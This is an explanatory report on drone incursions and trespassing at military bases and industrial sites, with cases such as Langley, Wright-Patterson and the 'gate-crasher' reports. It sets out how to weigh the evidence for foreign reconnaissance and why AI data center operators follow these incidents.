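# Drone overflights and trespassing by foreign nationals as reconnaissance of sensitive facilities

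## What the incidents are and why data center operators follow them

Drone overflights and trespassing by foreign nationals are two kinds of security incident at military bases, power plants and other sensitive sites. In an overflight, usually called an incursion, someone flies a drone into the site's airspace without permission. In a trespassing incident, a foreign national walks or drives in, or stands at the fence taking pictures. Some US officials consider both reconnaissance, meaning observation of a site to gather information for later use, and suspect that a foreign state, often China, arranged them. In most cases nobody has publicly shown who sent the drone or the person.

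Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026), an industry briefing, reports very few publicly recorded drone incidents at data centers. Operators still follow the military cases, partly because those are the ones in which prosecutors have had to present facts in court, and partly because data centers abroad were attacked from the air in 2026.

### Drones overhead and people at the fence

The best-known American drone case is Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where personnel reported drones on a series of nights in December 2023. A more recent case occurred on November 13, 2026 at RAF Lakenheath, an English base that the US Air Force operates. *US Air Force Responds to Drone Activity at RAF Lakenheath Base* (Parry, 2026) reported that security forces had responded to suspected drone activity, but gave no number of drones and named no suspect. Two weeks later, *US forces repelled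 drones at British air base* (Slayton, 2026) cited a Financial Times account in which officials described roughly half a dozen drones, said US personnel had repelled them with counter-drone systems, and suspected Iran. Neither government recovered a drone. Operators of civilian nuclear facilities in the US filed 67 drone reports covering February 2024 to March 2026, according to the regulator's records described in *NRC Records* (Moltzen, 2026). At River Bend Station in Louisiana, five drones came within 100 feet of the reactor.

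US officials use the term "gate-crashers" for people, usually Chinese nationals, who enter or try to enter a sensitive site without permission, by accident or on purpose. Officials told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that there had been as many as 100 such incidents, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *WSJ Report* (2023). In October 2024, federal prosecutors charged five Chinese nationals in connection with trespassing at Camp Grayling, a Michigan training site, during a large reserve exercise the year before, according to Rep. Bergman's office's *Letter to DOD on CCP Breaches at Military Bases* (2024). Another Chinese national, Qilin Wu, stayed outside Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, home of the B-2 bomber. Patrolmen found him near the perimeter on December 2, 2025, and told him not to take pictures, but he came back the next day. His phone held 18 images and videos,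 including some of the perimeter fencing and a gate, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Unlawfully Photographing Air Force Base*. He pleaded guilty and got six months in custody.

Some cases involve both a foreign national and a drone. Yinpiao Zhou, a Chinese national living in California, flew a small drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in November 2024, after the launch of a US reconnaissance satellite. According to Brading's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, Zhou was sentenced to four months, which he had already served.

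Incidents at private industrial sites get less attention, though they are closer to a data center's situation. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration or FAA (2026), listed several when it proposed a new rule in May:

- In 2015 guards at a New Jersey oil refinery approached a man flying a drone, and he accidentally crashed it into a truck.
- In July 2020 officials recovered a drone near a Pennsylvania electrical substation. It was trailing a thick copper wire, and security agencies believe that its operator meant to cause a short circuit.
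- In March 2021 a police officer tracked down the operator of a drone near a Louisiana pipeline and learned that the operator had taken pictures.
- In July 2022 observers saw several drones pass a few feet above a Louisiana chemical plant at night, then split off in two directions.

The flight with the copper wire looks like attempted sabotage. The other flights could have been anything from hobby flying to the early stage of a plot.

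### What a small drone can do, and the rules it flies under

A consumer drone is enough to photograph a large site from the air. In January 2025, Xiao Guang Pan, a Canadian tourist, took nearly 2,000 photos and videos around Cape Canaveral with a Mavic, a camera drone made by the Chinese company DJI. More than 250 of them showed military infrastructure, including submarine docks and munitions bunkers, according to Florida Media Now's *Man Enters Guilty Plea After Drone Surveillance at Cape Canaveral* (2025). Zhou's drone flew for nearly an hour and reached about 5,280 feet, according to court papers cited by DroneXL (2025). Manufacturers advertise radio links of several miles in open country for such models, so the pilot may be well out of guards' sight. Some models also carry thermal cameras, so the pilot can tell from the heat which machines are running.

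Most drone flights in the United States fall under either Part 107, the FAA's rule for routine flights of drones under 55 pounds, or lighter conditions for hobbyists. Part 107 requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight and no higher than 400 feet above the ground, except close to a tall structure. Hobbyists have nearly the same height limit. Zhou flew at about thirteen times that height. But a drone that hovers 350 feet directly above a building and films it may not be breaking any aviation rule.

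Owners must register most drones with the FAA. The main exception is a hobby drone of 0.55 pounds or less. Rupprecht Law, an aviation law practice, says people often get this wrong because the same drone needs registration when someone flies it commercially under Part 107.

Registered drones are also subject to Remote ID, a radio broadcast of the drone's identity and position during flight, usually over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones* lists three ways to comply. A drone with built-in equipment broadcasts its own location and that of its control station, where the pilot is. An older drone with an add-on module broadcasts its takeoff point instead of the control station's location. The pilot may have walked away from that point but must keep the drone in view. A drone with neither may fly only within its pilot's sight and inside an area the FAA has set aside for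 such aircraft. Both kinds of broadcast also include altitude, velocity, a time mark and a unique identifier, according to an FAA message list. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal, often with an ordinary phone, but the identifier is only a serial number or a temporary session code, and linking it to an owner requires the FAA's records.

Remote ID is a very good way for a security team to find drone operators who aren't trying to hide. The absence of a signal alone reveals little about intent. The drone may belong to someone who disabled Remote ID or built an aircraft without it, but it may also be a toy under 0.55 pounds, part of a light show with an FAA exemption, or a model flying in an area the FAA has set aside for flights without Remote ID.

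### Who controls the air and who controls the ground

A company does not control flights above its land. Federal law gives the public a right of transit through navigable airspace and gives the FAA exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of that airspace, overriding state and local attempts to regulate these matters. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Causby* (1946) that landowners own at least as much of the airspace just above their property as they can occupy or use. But how low a drone must fly to trespass is still unsettled, and a flight at 300 feet would be a poor test case.

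Only the federal government can close the airspace over a site. It has declared the air over some military installations national defense airspace, where an unauthorized flight can be a crime. In 2016, Congress told the FAA to create a process for requesting restrictions over private sites, and the agency proposed a rule to do so in May 2026. The rule would give companies no new power to jam, seize or shoot down drones, which federal law reserves almost entirely to government agencies.

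The gap in protection between a base and a private campus is just as wide on the ground. A base has armed military guards and its own federal statutes. One of those statutes, together with an order that President Truman signed in 1950, forbids unauthorized pictures of designated military installations and equipment. Prosecutors used it against Wu, but the ban is less clear-cut than it sounds. The Aviationist's *Chinese National Sentenced to Six Months After Unlawfully Photographing Whiteman AFB* (2026) notes that photographing bases from public land is generally lawful in the United States and that plane spotters do it all the time. Brading's *Cold War-era law finds new use at America’s B-2 bomber base* reports the investigators' explanation that Wu's case was different because he returned after a warning and photographed more than the aircraft.

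No such statute protects an ordinary commercial data center. Its private guards can tell a visitor to leave and call the police, and it can rely on state trespass law. Photographing it from a public road with a long lens is normally legal, and a guard's warning to stop, which was so important in the Whiteman case, would have no legal force there.

### What a campus contains, and who might want to look at it

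An AI data center campus is a privately run site that houses racks of specialized chips for training or running large AI models, along with the power supply and cooling they need. The company DataOne is building one in Vineland, New Jersey, to supply computing power to Microsoft. Hayes (2026), in *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*, puts the project at $17 billion and its design load at up to 350 megawatts, more than double what the whole city uses now. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) describes several larger campuses, with designs that approach or exceed a gigawatt.

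The most valuable thing on such a site may be an AI model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A drone camera can't see the weights, so watching from outside would help a thief only indirectly, for example by showing where staff and deliveries enter or how guards respond to an alarm. A foreign government could also reasonably want to know how many advanced chips a rival has and of what type. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022.

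Most power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where it can be photographed. An intelligence service can use it to roughly estimate a site's computing capacity, because the electricity supply limits how many chips the site can run. The equipment also matters to anyone planning sabotage, since a hall without power or cooling has to shut down.

That last interest was speculative until March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites the attack as a reason to treat the location of AI sites as a strategic choice. Iran then warned that other US technology companies could be next, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). In October, Ofonagoro's *Drone Strikes Hit Three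 Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services* (2026) described damage to three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex. The FBI has stepped up its contacts with data center owners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026). The strikes are evidence that an enemy will attack data centers in wartime, but they are of little help to an operator in Ohio or Texas trying to work out who is flying drones over its site.

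The person flying a drone over a data center could well be a reporter. In August 2026, journalists from the news organization Floodlight filmed the Vineland site with a thermal camera on a drone and found at least 45 of its 62 gas generators running, none with a permit (Simon, 2026, *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*).

### Three questions to ask of any incident

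*Did it happen as reported?* People mistake aircraft lights and planets for drones at night, and the US government keeps no comprehensive database of drone events to check reports against. The 67 nuclear reports are a count of filings, so the number of drones may differ. At Lakenheath, the public waited two weeks for a number, which came from officials the newspaper did not name. A radar track, a Remote ID log or the drone itself is much stronger evidence than several witnesses' accounts of the same light.

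Unauthorized drone flights are common enough that carelessness is a more reasonable starting assumption than reconnaissance. US agencies seized more than 600 drones near stadiums and fan zones during the 2026 World Cup, according to ASIS International (2026), a security professionals' association, and the FAA believes that most operators who fly near sensitive facilities mean no harm. Reconnaissance becomes more likely when a visitor returns after a warning, or says he came for the airplanes but has taken pictures of gates and fencing. Reconnaissance need not be hostile. Floodlight's flight fits the definition because the reporters were gathering information about a site for later use.

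Attribution means showing who operated a drone or sent a person, and for whom. A suspect's nationality is not enough to show that a state was involved. That usually requires evidence of tasking, meaning that a foreign intelligence service instructed or paid someone to collect particular information. Some suspects are not foreigners. The Justice Department charged a 66-year-old Maryland man after drone footage of a sensitive defense facility appeared on a YouTube channel in September 2025.

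The case of Weiheng Zeng, a Chinese student at a Canadian university, shows what such evidence might look like. In an affidavit described in AM800 CKLW's *Ontario student accused of taking airport photos for Chinese official* (2026), an FBI agent alleges that a contact Zeng believed to be a Chinese official sent him to photograph particular places around airports, including private FedEx facilities, and mailed him SIM cards for their messages. Cooper (2026), in *FBI Says Chinese National Studying In Canada Took Paid Taskings*, adds allegations of a $20 to $30 payment for each accepted photograph and a cover story for Zeng to give if anyone stopped him. No court has tested these allegations, and Zeng is charged with making false statements, not espionage. In Wu's case, neither the Justice Department nor Brading mentions a contact, a payment or an instruction from anyone.

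## Drones over military bases: what was seen and what was established

Guards can question a trespasser, but when they report a drone, they often have only a light in the night sky and a guess about its distance. It therefore makes sense to establish what the evidence for a drone is before arguing about who sent it. Details of these incidents come from sensor records (a radar track, a radio signal, or a video with a time and place attached), eyewitness estimates, or press accounts of what officials told reporters months later. Langley Air Force Base is a useful example because the guards' written statements are public, while almost all of the sensor data is still secret.

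### Seventeen nights at Langley

Langley, on the Virginia coast, is one of the few bases that host F-22 stealth fighters. Guards there first reported drones on the evening of December 6, 2023. *Mysterious Drones Swarmed Langley AFB For Weeks* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2024) made the details public in March 2024, when it published a statement from the base. A spokesperson confirmed multiple incursions throughout December by drones that varied in number, size and type.

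That October the Wall Street Journal published a long account based partly on the recollections of General Mark Kelly, the highest-ranking officer to see the drones. Most of the well-known details come from that article, usually by way of other outlets. The Jerusalem Post, retelling it, wrote that the drones came over 17 nights, until December 23. December 6 to 23 is 18 nights, so the nights may have been counted differently. Fox News, which also relayed the Journal's account, reported Kelly's estimate that the first drone he saw was about 20 feet long.

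The best evidence about individual nights comes from 22 guard statements and an incident report, which Warfel and Sharp obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and described in *Witness Statements Reveal Alarming 'Drone' Incursions Over Langley Air Force Base* (2024). At 6:45 p.m. on December 6, someone reported a possible drone over a fitness center to the base's operations center, which told every patrol to search its sector. Guards estimated 15 to 20 drones that night, each with four rotors and a camera. One guard saw nine in a diamond formation heading for the flight line, where the base services and parks its aircraft, and lost sight of them over the bay. Patrols searched twice more after midnight and found nothing.

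The evidence from later nights was less consistent. On December 7, one guard saw about six drones. Another claimed to have verified that one object was a fixed-wing drone, although other witnesses described hovering. Before dawn on December 15, a guard responded to four sightings in 40 minutes and saw a drone at only one of them.

For *How the U.S. is confronting the threat posed by drones*, CBS News later interviewed Kelly, who had watched from a squadron's roof, and Jonathan Butner, a civilian who filmed lights from his family's cabin across the James River. It also interviewed General Glen VanHerck, the former head of US Northern Command (NORTHCOM) and NORAD, which defend North American airspace.

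| Detail | Account | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First night | December 6 | Official statement and guards' incident report |
| Last night | December 23 | Press account (The Jerusalem Post) |
| Hours, according to Kelly | Every evening, from 30 to 45 minutes after sunset (CBS News) or 45 minutes to an hour after it (Fox News) | Press accounts of what others had told Kelly |
| Hours, according to guards | 6:45 to 11:30 p.m. on December 6; 5:40 to 6:20 a.m. on December 15 | Eyewitness reports in base records |
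| Number | 15 to 20 on December 6 (guards); 20 to 30 sightings (Kelly); more than 40 on December 14 (Butner) | Eyewitness estimates |
| Size | 3 feet by 3 feet (guards); from a store-bought quadcopter to a small car (Kelly) | Eyewitness estimates |
| Speed | More than 100 miles an hour (Kelly) | Eyewitness estimate |
| Altitude | 1,500 to 2,000 feet (guards); 3,000 to 4,000 feet (Kelly) | Eyewitness estimates |
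| Radio signals | Smaller quadcopters did not use the usual commercial band | Press account of unreleased analysis |
| Official video | Drones of various sizes over the F-22 flight line (VanHerck) | Unreleased sensor record, described by an official |
| Butner's video | Flashing lights, without clear shapes | Public sensor record |

Most of the numbers that people repeat about Langley are therefore estimates based on lights seen at night. The eye measures angles, so a witness who doesn't know an object's distance can't work out its size or speed. Suppose Kelly's drone was 20 feet long, 3,500 feet away and flying at 100 miles an hour. A 100-foot jet five times as far away, flying at 500 miles an hour, would look just as long and cross the sky just as fast. This doesn't show that Kelly saw a jet. He is a veteran fighter pilot, and he said the objects sounded like a parade of lawn mowers, which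 is not much like the sound of a jet three miles away. But his estimate of 20 feet still depends on his judgment of the distance.

The cameras mentioned in the incident report would also have been hard to see with the naked eye. At 1,500 feet, a camera 3 inches wide spans about half a minute of arc, and normal eyesight resolves about one minute. The guards may have had binoculars, some drones may have flown much lower than reported, or the guards may have assumed that the quadcopters carried cameras, as most do.

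Some details also changed as outlets copied them. Global News gave the speed of Kelly's drone as 100 kilometers an hour instead of 100 miles. The evidence for a punctual evening schedule is also weaker than it sounds. The sun sets at Langley a little before 5 p.m. in early December, so the first call on December 6 came about two hours after sunset, and several of the December 15 sightings were before dawn.

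The radio evidence could be the strongest item in the table. Airliners and planets don't send drone control signals, so a signal from the right direction would show that at least some of the objects were drones. But the retelling doesn't make clear whether analysts picked up transmissions on an unusual band or listened on the usual one and heard nothing. Hearing nothing would be consistent with either an unusual drone or an airplane.

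### The response, and what officials concluded

Guards tried to use Dronebusters, handheld devices that detect a drone and jam its link to the controller. One guard's device failed to register an object. Local police chased drones for two nights by car and on foot without much success. The base canceled night training flights and moved F-22s to another base. VanHerck sent fighters, airborne radar planes and helicopters to help categorize the objects. Plane spotters tracked what looked like F-16 patrols around December 12, and the following week a NASA research jet with a powerful camera circled the base. These flights may have helped the search, but they also put more moving lights in the sky for people to report.

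Ground radar did not help much, because NORAD's radars date from the Cold War and are meant to detect aircraft and missiles at high altitude. Crews had also set them to ignore anything that resembled a bird. Officials at White House meetings considered nets and jamming, but The Washington Times (2024) reported that the military had taken no action to destroy or disable the drones.

One guard leaving the base saw a possible pilot, a man in a grey hoodie across the street who was holding a large remote control and looking up at something in flight. He was next to a small car with antennas on its roof. Matthew Pines, an intelligence analyst, told Warfel and Sharp that someone should have interviewed the man, though Pines doubted that one reckless hobbyist could have controlled so many drones.

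The Pentagon said publicly that the incursions happened and did not appear hostile. Its spokeswoman, Sabrina Singh, said in October 2024 that the military was still assessing who had controlled the drones, according to WHRO's *The Pentagon confirmed a swarm of drones violated Langley airspace*. The apparent lack of hostility is weak evidence against reconnaissance, since a drone that only takes pictures doesn't look hostile either.

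VanHerck's successor, General Gregory Guillot, was more open about how little he knew. In an interview with The War Zone from the same month, *Here’s What NORAD’s Commander Just Told Us*, he said he could give only the rough number and altitude of the drones. He didn't know whether anyone had tracked them to a landing point, or whether a ship could have launched them. He was confident they were small drones, and he knew of no foreign connection, "organized or unorganized". By early 2025 he had told Congress that some of the drones over US sites might have been spying, without saying for whom. He also told CBS News that the Langley investigation was still open.

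The most definite statement since then came from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In August 2026 he told a reporter that the Langley objects "mostly ended up being Chinese drones" (Laslo, 2026, *Senator Warner*). The remark deserves some weight because Warner receives classified briefings. But when Laslo asked whether he had seen the drones or any pictures of them, he said no and offered to ask around. "Chinese drones" could also mean drones made in China, as a large share of American hobbyists' drones are. His remark is only a hint that an official finding may exist.

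### How other cases compare

In October 2023, two months before Langley, a government site for nuclear weapons experiments near Las Vegas detected four drones over three days, and employees saw a fifth. Task & Purpose's *Drones swarmed a military base for days* took this from the Journal's article. There were fewer drones than at Langley, but the evidence is probably better because the site itself detected most of them. As at Langley, the operator is unknown.

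In another 2023 case in the western United States, six federal agents near a sensitive security site reported glowing orange "mother orbs" that released smaller red objects. The Pentagon's office for unidentified objects compared their accounts with flight logs, radar data and ADS-B, the position signal that most airplanes broadcast. This left about 40% of the reported activity unexplained, according to Fox News' *Pentagon files reveal agents' reports of 'orbs launching orbs'*. Nobody has shown that this case was connected to the drones near Las Vegas.

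In November 2024 drones disrupted operations at RAF Lakenheath, where the US has stored nuclear weapons in the past. The US Air Force confirmed that small drones were present there and at other British bases it uses, including Mildenhall and Feltwell, but did not say who was operating them.

#### New Jersey and Wright-Patterson

The New Jersey wave began at about the same time. The Army confirmed 11 drone sightings over Picatinny Arsenal, where it develops weapons. People across the region then began watching the sky, and within weeks there were more than 5,000 reports, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records. Fortune's *Authorities have no clue where mystery New Jersey drones are coming from* (2024) described how the sightings spread to military bases and homes in other states.

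Most of the sightings in the wave turned out to have ordinary explanations. The FBI said about 100 of the reports had produced leads worth following. The Coast Guard found no evidence that vessels off the coast were involved on behalf of a foreign power. *Drones over New Jersey?*, a discussion on Metabunk, a forum for checking strange claims, covers federal transportation security documents that trace particular incidents to airplanes and helicopters. According to AAP's *Videos of giant drones over US cities are a flight of fancy*, the Pentagon's press secretary thought the vast majority of the drones were probably recreational, with others in commercial or police use. In January 2025 the White House said the FAA had authorized many of the flights for research and other purposes. These explanations cover the wave as a whole but don't account for each of the 11 sightings at Picatinny.

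The best public test of guards' sightings comes from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, which closed its airspace that December after security forces reported drones. The Air Force later released statements and seven videos, all from the night of December 16. West, the administrator of Metabunk, and other users examined them in *Wright Patterson Drone Documents and Video*. The method is simple enough for a private security team to copy:

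1. Read the time and the camera's location from the original video file.
2. Use a building, a light pole or a star in the picture to work out which way the camera was pointing.
3. Look up which airplanes were in that direction at that moment, using public flight-tracking data.

None of the seven cases showed a drone. In one video, the blinking light over a building was a FedEx cargo plane flying away from the camera. When the camera panned right, it caught three fainter lights, the nearest of which was another airplane, about 18 miles away and 18,000 feet up. In another case, a witness put an object 500 feet from the runway when the matching airplane was at almost 6,000 feet. One video fit several airplanes until a user narrowed them down using the stars in the corner of the frame.

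That is strong evidence that trained guards on alert can mistake distant airliners for drones over their own base, but it doesn't explain every sighting at Wright-Patterson. On December 13, three days before the videos, patrols described a black object about 6 inches across, with four propellers, about 20 feet above a fire station. An object that close is much harder to misidentify, and a small quadcopter is a reasonable explanation. The Black Vault, which obtained the records, considers the incidents unresolved, and that seems right for December 13. One or two real drones may have put the guards on alert, and the other sightings may have been airplanes.

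#### Europe in autumn 2025

Drone sightings closed Copenhagen and Oslo airports for several hours on September 22, 2025. In the following days Danish authorities reported drones near several other airports and military bases. In November Belgium reported drones over Kleine-Brogel, an air base widely believed to store US nuclear weapons. Danish officials suspected a capable, organized operator, and their prime minister would not rule out Russia, but they published no proof of who was responsible.

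In the Polish case earlier that month, by contrast, the drones' existence and origin were not in dispute. On the night of September 9, around 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Fighter jets shot some of them down, and people found wreckage in fields. The argument afterwards was about whether Russia had meant to send them there.

#### The main cases of 2026

In March 2026, unidentified drones repeatedly hovered around Barksdale Air Force Base, a bomber base in Louisiana, according to PBS News Hour's *Drone swarms over key U.S. military bases raise concerns* (2026). The repeated sightings make it less likely that someone mistook a single light for a drone, but as at Langley, they don't show who was flying the drones.

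Officials have gone further in naming a state over the Lakenheath incident of November 13, 2026 than over any other. The Air Force initially said the suspected drones had not affected personnel, aircraft or infrastructure, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. Air Force responds to suspected drones over RAF Lakenheath* (2026). The headline of Stassis (2026), *US forces respond to unauthorized drone activity at RAF Lakenheath*, published by December 1, omits the word "suspected", but the change in wording doesn't confirm anything.

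The officials' suspicion of Iran is plausible in context. Two government officials told Turse (2026, *Pentagon Fears Drone Attacks on U.S. and Foreign Bases*) about plots against bases in Europe, including one against US bombers at a British air base. Such threats are a reason for greater initial suspicion, but they aren't evidence of what was in the sky that evening.

Even when a drone is correctly detected, its owner can be misidentified. In February 2026, the US military used a laser to bring down a US Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas, a mistake that lawmakers disclosed (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*).

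### What the yearly counts measure

NORAD said in October 2024 that bases had reported more than 600 incursions since 2022, or about 18 a month if the count started in January 2022. Rear Admiral Paul Spedero told Congress that more than 350 drones had flown over or near bases in the United States in 2024, about 29 a month, according to WHRO (2025). Guillot described the 350 as detections, spread over about 100 installations. The latest figure is one to two incursions a day, or roughly 365 to 730 a year. This figure is second-hand. Cory Siskind, the head of a company that sells drone analysis software to the Air Force, cited NORTHCOM's commander for it in Vincent (2026), *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*.

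The commander could not tell whether this apparent steep growth came from more drones or from more systems to detect them. Bases have installed a lot of detection equipment since the Langley incursions. The figures also variously count incursions, drones or detections. A night with 15 drones could be counted as one incursion or 15, and two guards' reports of the same flight could be counted twice. Outsiders can't resolve these questions because most of the detailed tallies are classified.

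The records behind the counts may not be very good either. Siskind told Vincent that service members on recent deployments still logged sightings in spreadsheets and turned them into a slide for their commander every day. Her company profits from that problem, so she has a reason to stress it. She also said that Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport planes, wants to know whether each drone's operator is careless, clueless or criminal, which is a sensible way to frame the main question. None of the published totals divides incursions that way, so they can't be used as a count of spy flights.

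### The dispute over who flew them

VanHerck argues that hobbyists were not behind the Langley flights, mainly because there were so many drones, some were large, and they kept coming for more than two weeks. A hobbyist who strayed over a base by accident would normally stop after one night, and one who did it deliberately would risk federal charges for little gain. The targets would also interest a foreign intelligence service. Langley hosts F-22s, which are among the most advanced American fighters, and witnesses also reported drones at Naval Station Norfolk. Besides taking pictures, an observer can use such flights to learn how quickly guards respond, which radars come on and where commanders move aircraft when they are worried. There are also precedents for foreign interest. A Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the country in February 2023, and in 2019 the Navy suspected a Hong Kong-flagged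 freighter of launching drones around its warships, though it couldn't prove it.

The main objection to the foreign-state theory is that guards described flashing red, green and white lights, which someone spying on a base at night could switch off. Justin Malveaux, a member of a Virginia drone pilots' group, cited the lights when he told Warfel and Sharp that he doubted a foreign government was responsible. The commentator Marik von Rennenkampff called flying with them on some of the worst spying technique imaginable. Defenders of the theory can answer that the operators wanted to be seen, and VanHerck has suggested that the aim could have been to embarrass the United States. That is possible, but the theory then fits lit and unlit drones equally well, so the lights are not evidence for it.

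People who favor an innocent explanation point out that nobody recovered a drone or published a clear picture of one. A senior official in the Biden White House told CBS News that the flights were likely the work of hobbyists. The lights the guards reported also match the red, green and white lights on airplanes, though many drones have similar ones. Butner said that the objects came in one at a time, "almost, like, on a conveyor belt", and planes lining up to land at an airport look much like that. One video that people shared online as footage of the Langley drones apparently shows a kite, judging by the label on the Metabunk thread *Langley AFB video on Reddit & Twitter*.

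But airliners don't explain all the Langley sightings well. Nobody has matched them to particular flights, as West and others did for Wright-Patterson. Kelly heard engines, and VanHerck says he has seen video of drones over the flight line. Guillot, who had access to far more information than the public, was sure the objects were small drones. Hobbyists' drones would better explain the engine noise and the video, but they don't easily explain more than two weeks of flights during a large federal search. A Chinese student crashed a drone near a shipyard in the same region in January 2024, but investigators found no link between him and the Chinese government.

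The sightings were most likely a mix of real drones, probably fewer than the guards counted, and aircraft that people mistook for drones once they were expecting them. It is not known who flew the real drones. The duration of the sightings and the choice of target make a foreign state a serious possibility, more so than for a single light over an ordinary base. A recovered drone, a radio recording or a track back to a launch point could settle much of the argument, but nobody has published evidence of this kind.

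### How much one night-time sighting is worth

A worked example can show why a sighting should usually move a judgment of state reconnaissance so little. **All of its numbers are invented.**

Picture 1,000 industrial campuses in the same month. A foreign state is flying camera drones over 10 of them, or 1%. At 6 of those 10, guards notice lights at night and file a drone report. Nothing of the kind is happening at the other 990, but guards at 297 of them (30%) file the same sort of report anyway, because of airliners, planets and a neighbor's new quadcopter. Altogether 303 campuses have a report, and a state is watching 6 of them:

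6 / (6 + 297) ≈ 2%

The report doubles the probability that a state is watching, from 1% to 2%. A report turns up 60% of the time when a state is watching and 30% of the time when none is, so the likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. The security manager multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 2 to get 2 to 99.

Better evidence raises the probability much more. Suppose that radar and a good camera confirm a real drone at 5 of the 6 watched campuses and at 45 of the other 297. Among campuses with a confirmed drone, the probability is 5 in 50, or 10%. Suppose also that the drone returns on several nights without broadcasting Remote ID at 4 of those 5 campuses and at 6 of the 45. Among these campuses, the probability rises to 4 in 10. That is more than enough to justify a call to the FBI, though it's still more likely than not that no foreign state is involved.

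The starting probability also matters. If a state were watching 10% of the campuses, perhaps because it was at war and had threatened data centers, the first report alone would raise the probability to about 18% (60 in 330). Publicity makes a report weaker evidence. When a wave of news stories leads more people to watch the sky, as in New Jersey, guards might file reports at 60% of the unwatched campuses too. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and a report would leave the probability unchanged.

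A second guard's report of the same light is weaker confirmation than it seems, because whatever misled the first guard will probably mislead the second. A radio detection or a radar track is stronger evidence because it goes wrong for different reasons. The simplest independent check is to film the light with the phone's location switched on and a building in the frame, then compare the video with flight-tracking data. A good match can identify the aircraft within minutes, but some military and police aircraft don't appear in that data, so the lack of a match doesn't prove that the light was a drone.

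## The "gate-crasher" reports of trespass at military sites

Guards who stop someone at a gate usually can't tell why the person came, though the incident itself is rarely in doubt. Some US officials think that China sends people posing as tourists to bases. As evidence, politicians and commentators most often cite the count of as many as 100 gate-crasher incidents.

### Where the number came from

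Gordon Lubold, Warren Strobel and Aruna Viswanatha reported the number in the Wall Street Journal in early September 2023, citing unnamed US officials. It includes people who got in and people whom guards turned away, at military bases and other federal sites. The officials gave the period only as "recent years".

The Defense Department, the FBI and other agencies held a review in 2022 to try to limit the incidents, according to Reuters' *Chinese gatecrashers at US bases raise espionage concerns*. The part the Pentagon has described dealt with the physical security of its roughly 1,400 gates, so it may not have reached any conclusion about who sent the trespassers.

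Fox News, summarizing the Journal's article, reported that nobody knew how many of the incidents were benign and that few, if any, had led to espionage charges. The officials didn't say how many people had faced trespassing charges, or how many people of other nationalities had done the same.

The claim became stronger as politicians repeated it. Two weeks later, members of the House Select Committee on China wrote of reports that Chinese citizens may have attempted "more than one hundred acts of espionage", in a letter published by Rep. Hinson's office (2023). This wording turned an upper limit into a minimum and entries of unknown purpose into attempted spying. *Sen. Cruz Introduces Legislation to Crack Down on Foreign Espionage*, from Sen. Cruz's office, later argued that the number "points to a centralized and focused espionage effort", though the number alone can't show that.

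### The reported incidents

The Journal's examples vary a lot in how suspicious they are:

- **White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico.** Chinese nationals who said they were visiting White Sands National Park crossed into the neighboring missile range and took pictures. This happened more than once. The range surrounds the park, so a visitor could cross the boundary by accident. The Select Committee's letter adds that in one case the visitors reached numerous missile sites and used a drone, which would be much harder to explain as a wrong turn.
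- **Cape Canaveral, Florida.** Chinese nationals went scuba diving in murky water near a launch site for spy satellites. Murky water is a poor place to dive for fun, so this is one of the stranger cases. It was still under investigation in 2023.
- **Key West, Florida.** Chinese nationals repeatedly swam near a military intelligence center and took pictures.
- **Fort Wainwright, Alaska.** A group tried to push past the guards, saying they had a reservation at a hotel on the base. Guards could have checked that with a phone call, but neither Fox News nor *Chinese Nationals Posing as Tourists Have Accessed US Military Bases* (2023) mentions whether they did.
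- **Restaurants on bases.** Some visitors said Google Maps had directed them to the nearest McDonald's or Burger King, which turned out to be on a base. Many American bases do have fast-food restaurants, and map applications list them.
- **The White House.** Visitors left their tours to photograph the grounds, communications equipment and the positions of guards.

Officials also said that most of the incidents took place in rural areas, away from tourist attractions and commercial airports, which would count against the explanation that the trespassers were lost tourists. But the best-known incidents were at White Sands, Key West, Cape Canaveral and the White House, which all attract large numbers of tourists. The officials' claim must rest mainly on incidents they haven't described, which outsiders can't check.

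### The theory that someone sent them

The officials suspect that the Chinese government compels some of these visitors to test security at a site and report back. Someone who drives up to a gate and acts confused can learn how closely guards check documents and how they react when a car doesn't stop. A former Senate Intelligence Committee official told the Journal that China can send many people because the US government will struggle to prove anything worse than trespassing against the few who get caught.

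This makes sense as a method and would explain why there are so few espionage charges. But there would also be few charges if nearly all the visitors were lost, so the small number of charges is weak evidence either way.

The officials' main evidence is that many of the visitors gave answers that sounded scripted, saying they were lost tourists. Tourists who really were lost would say the same thing, and those with little English would probably use the same few words. The answers would be stronger evidence if several unconnected visitors had shared an odd detail, or if guards had caught them in a lie. Their claim to be lost is easy to test, since a phone normally keeps a record of recent searches and routes.

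Members of Congress have also pointed to China's National Intelligence Law. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer & Grothman Probe Reports of Chinese Espionage Efforts* (2023), the law requires citizens to assist the intelligence services, even while abroad. This makes it easier for an intelligence officer to pressure a student or tourist. But the law applies to every Chinese citizen, so it can't help a guard decide whether anyone sent the person at the gate.

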